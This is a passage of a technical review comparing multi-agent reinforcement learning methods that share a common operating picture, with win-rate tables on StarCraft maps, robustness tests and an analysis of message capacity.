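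The COP team did better than the team that received the true state, so more information can't explain its whole advantage. Yu and colleagues also found that information alone doesn't make a team robust when they gave QMIX agents without messages a longer sight range. Raising the range from 15 to 20 increased the win rate in training from 66.7% to 72.2%, but reduced it in test 3 from 35.1% to 9.0%. With a range of 30, the agents won 98.9% in training and 94.3%, 67.7% and 48.5% in the three tests, matching the COP team except in test 3.

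The results were less clear on the other two maps. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, the COP team won 78.0%, 61.2% and 19.9% of the test battles, compared with 78.2%, 49.3% and 15.5% for the team with the true state. On 3s_vs_5z, it won 12.9%, 96.0% and 80.5%, while QMIX without messages won 63.0%, 94.4% and 88.9%. Yu and colleagues write that their method did best in eight of the nine tests, but in their tables it did best in only five. It beat NDQ, TarMAC and MASIA in all nine.

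Yu and colleagues also reduced the length of the vectors that agents send on 1o_10b_vs_1r.

| Numbers per vector | Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| 16 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| 8 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 62.3 | 63.3 |

Even with four numbers, the COP team won more often than any other team in the previous table. This doesn't show that four numbers are enough to describe the battle, because the agents also knew the initial state, and disabling their messages made little difference on this map.

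### A second comparison

Sur and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own version of the system and added TigerClaw. The first column of the table gives the average win rate over all eleven settings, three from training and eight with shifted starts. The other columns give the win rate for each shifted start, in percent.

| Team | Average | 1o_10b_vs_1r | 3s_vs_5z | TigerClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
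| COP | 83.7 | 99, 68, 78 | 78, 54, 77 | 91, 86 |
| QMIX with raw observations | 80.1 | 96, 56, 25 | 85, 94, 80 | 89, 71 |
| QMIX with the initial state | 79.2 | 98, 74, 85 | 11, 74, 71 | 89, 79 |
| QMIX, no messages | 69.0 | 45, 29, 40 | 87, 75, 91 | 84, 73 |
| TarMAC | 64.5 | 60, 39, 20 | 62, 93, 46 | 76, 77 |

Sur and colleagues compare their method's average of 0.837 with the 0.645 of TarMAC, the next best method that learns what to send. But agents that shared their raw observations averaged 0.80, and agents that knew only the initial state and sent nothing averaged 0.79.

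The best team also depends on the map. The COP team did best on TigerClaw, but on 3s_vs_5z, QMIX without messages beat it in all three tests. The Stalkers on 3s_vs_5z need little help from their teammates, and extra inputs may mislead them when the starting positions are unfamiliar.

The two papers' results for 3s_vs_5z differ considerably, although Sur and colleagues refer to the earlier paper for details of the shifted starts. QMIX without messages won 63% of test 1 games in the earlier paper and 87% in the later one, while its win rate on test 2 fell from 94% to 75%. TarMAC's training win rate on 1o_10b_vs_1r also fell, from 91% to 62%. Different settings or luck in training could explain these differences, and neither paper's tables show how much results vary between training runs. The COP team's lead of less than four points over raw observations could easily be due to chance.

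### Shorter sight and lost GPS

Sur and colleagues also tested trained teams with a shorter sight range than in training. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Team | TigerClaw, 30 to 10 | 3s_vs_5z, 9 to 6 | 1o_10b_vs_1r, 9 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP | 64 | 94 | 92 |
| QMIX with raw observations | 65 | 11 | 91 |
| QMIX with the initial state | 53 | 57 | 98 |
| QMIX, no messages | 43 | 79 | 43 |

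Sur and colleagues describe the COP team as the most robust in all three scenarios. That is clearly true on 3s_vs_5z at a range of 6, but at a range of 3 every team lost every battle. On TigerClaw, sharing raw observations worked equally well at the shortest range, though the COP team was ahead at a range of 20 (81% against 74%). On 1o_10b_vs_1r, knowing the initial state helped more than the COP. They did not include TarMAC, NDQ or MASIA in this test.

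In another test, they trained COP teams with GPS and then switched it off for some or all agents.

| Map | GPS for all | GPS for some | No GPS | Retrained without GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 97 | 68 | 68 | 94 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 93 | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| TigerClaw | 87 | 85 | 73 | 88 |

On 1o_10b_vs_1r, a team trained without GPS won 94% of its games, so the task doesn't require GPS. The other team had learned to rely on GPS, and when the signal is lost, its networks receive zeros, which they may treat as a real position. Leaving the Overseer's GPS on didn't help, perhaps because a Baneling can't use the Overseer's position without its own. Sur and colleagues tested only COP teams, so these results don't show whether the picture made losing GPS less harmful.

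### What causes the gains

Unlike the other teams, a COP team gets an extra training signal from the state, may know the initial state, and sends messages that a decoder can turn into a readable picture. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to isolating each difference.

| Possible cause | Closest comparison | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | QMIX in the eleven settings of Sur and colleagues | 79% | 69% |
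| Communication | QMIX with raw observations, same settings | 80% | 69% |
| Extra training signal | BEPAL in football, from Huang and colleagues | 84% | 8% |
| Readable form | None | – | – |

Access to the initial state explains much of the gain on the scouting map, where it raised QMIX's win rate in training from 47% to 99%. Yu and colleagues' COP agents had this access, but earlier methods do not assume it, so the comparison with NDQ, TarMAC and MASIA is uneven. Sur and colleagues do not specify which of their COP teams had it.

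Communication helped on average, but sharing raw observations helped almost as much as the whole COP system. In the earlier paper, disabling the COP team's messages noticeably lowered its win rate in only one test.

The evidence that prediction losses help training comes from BEPAL and BAMS, which both did better with their losses than without them. BEPAL's agents do not need the decoder after training. Neither COP paper tests a team trained without the COP loss.

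Huang and colleagues also tested trained agents in new surroundings. Agents trained on a 12-by-12 grid with 10 obstacles needed 54.6 steps on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 obstacles, compared with 55.2 for agents trained on the larger grid. But the test didn't include agents trained without the prediction losses, so it doesn't show that predicting the state makes agents more robust.

The training signal must also have the right weight. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) reports that lowering the weight of the reconstruction loss reduced the team's reward. Raising the weight too far also reduced the reward slightly and made results more variable, because reconstruction began to dominate training. Bae and colleagues found that their agents did worse when they were not trained to judge how reliably they could recover the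 state.

It also matters which errors the loss penalises most. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, studied agents that share observations and use a network to fill in those that get lost. They weight the network's prediction error at each step in proportion to

$$\max(0,\,1+\lambda\hat A),$$

where $\hat A$ estimates how much better the agents' action was than expected. With $\lambda=0.5$, a step with $\hat A=2$ has a weight of 2, while one with $\hat A=-2$ has no weight. When fewer than 40% of messages arrived, this improved average returns by more than 20% in tasks where the usual loss had led to a collapse.

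What helps the team may therefore not help a human reader. A network that learns little from bad moves could make its worst predictions when the team is doing badly, which is when an operator most needs an accurate picture.

A team can perform better with a useful prediction than with accurate state information. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global State Prediction*, Bloom, Paliwal and colleagues (2023) simulated robots carrying an object past obstacles. Each robot shared one number, the average reading of its proximity sensors, and a network predicted how the group was about to turn. Robots that received this prediction did better than robots that received every teammate's position and velocity. The COP team similarly outperformed the team with the true state. In both cases, learning may be easier with a few relevant numbers than with a long list of accurate ones.

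The readable form probably has no effect of its own. In Sur and colleagues' system, the policy uses the agent's 64-number memory and not the decoded positions, so removing the decoder after training wouldn't change any action. Readability probably doesn't matter during training either. Suppose the designers multiply the true state $s$ by a fixed rotation matrix $R$, so that every number in the target becomes an unreadable mixture of positions and health. A rotation doesn't change distances, so for a decoder output $g$,

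$$\lVert Rg-Rs\rVert^2=\lVert g-s\rVert^2 .$$

A decoder whose last layer includes the same rotation makes errors of the same size and passes the same corrections back to the rest of the network. The agents should therefore learn about as much from the scrambled target as from the readable one. This argument applies to the squared-error losses but not to the hallucination penalty, which needs each unit's health as a separate number.

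To separate the other three causes, researchers could train the same system with and without the COP loss, the initial state and the messages, in all eight combinations. Each combination would require several training runs.

### Messages about plans

Designers can also give messages a structure without making them readable. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) placed two agents on a grid where they had to reach two different goals within 200 steps. Each agent could see only two cells away. In one design, agents learned to send a single bit per step. In the other, each agent used its policy to simulate its next three steps, and a network compressed these into a message.

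| Messages | 10×10 grid, success | 15×15 grid, success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One learned bit | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Plans | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Chauhan and Bera object that the learned message and the plan message differ in size, so the learned channel may simply have been too narrow. They describe the plan message as a continuous vector of unknown size, but Hill and colleagues specify eight symbols with eight possible values each. The plan message is therefore 24 bits, 24 times the size of the learned message.

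Hill and colleagues tried larger learned messages, but most of these teams never reached 1% success. One version used four symbols with 100 possible values each, or about 27 bits, which is more than the plan message. A larger channel alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap. However, the plan design also adds networks, so its advantage may not come from the content of the messages.

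The teams without messages may have had 0% success on the larger grids partly because their training failed, not only because they lacked information. On a 6-by-6 grid where agents could see three cells away, replacing every learned bit with a constant only reduced success from 31.9% to 30.3%, which suggests that the bit mattered little there.

The plan messages are not readable. Agents learn them from reward alone, and no loss makes the imagined steps match what the agents do next.

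Chauhan and Bera compared a readable code with a learned one, both two bits in size. The readable code had a large advantage in the robot-arm task, where agents had trouble finding a code of their own. It had a small advantage in the driving task (99.9% against 98.3%) and no advantage when two humanoids carried a box.

### Whether readable messages waste capacity

In Chauhan and Bera's small exact problems, the descriptive code lost 47% of the value of communication, but it could recover that loss with roughly twice as many bits. The loss therefore matters only when the channel cannot carry the extra bits.

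In their driving task, where the channel was limited to two bits per step, agents whose messages preserve the sender's observation reached the goal 93.1% of the time, compared with 98.3% for agents that learned their messages from reward ($p=0.050$). The scripted messages are just as easy to read and did better than both, because they give the sector, which is exactly the information the vehicle needs.

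The COP systems were probably far from such a limit. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) measures bandwidth as the length of a message times the number of rounds per step times the share of the team it reaches. By this measure, Sur and colleagues' agents send at least $32\times3=96$ numbers per step when everyone is in range, while Canesse and colleagues tested values from 64 down to 1.

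They found that TarMAC and other older methods usually performed worse as bandwidth fell. In CommNet and IC3Net, the message is the same vector that the policy uses, so shortening it also leaves the agent with less room for its own reasoning. Their own system keeps the message separate from the policy's vector and lost little performance, even with very short messages. Shortening messages can therefore hurt performance even when the messages still have enough room for their content.

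Yu and colleagues' shortest vectors also have far more capacity than they need to encode a Roach's position. Their four numbers take 128 bits at standard 32-bit precision, while 12 bits are enough to place a Roach on a 64-by-64 grid. Some messages may also be unnecessary, since *MUTE* trains agents to send fewer on both Overseer maps while preserving their return.

Sur and colleagues did not vary message size, leaving this to future work. A harder test would limit COP teams and reward-trained teams to the same few bits per step, on a map where the enemy moves and the initial state is unknown. Any bits used to encode the Roach's health would then be unavailable for its position.
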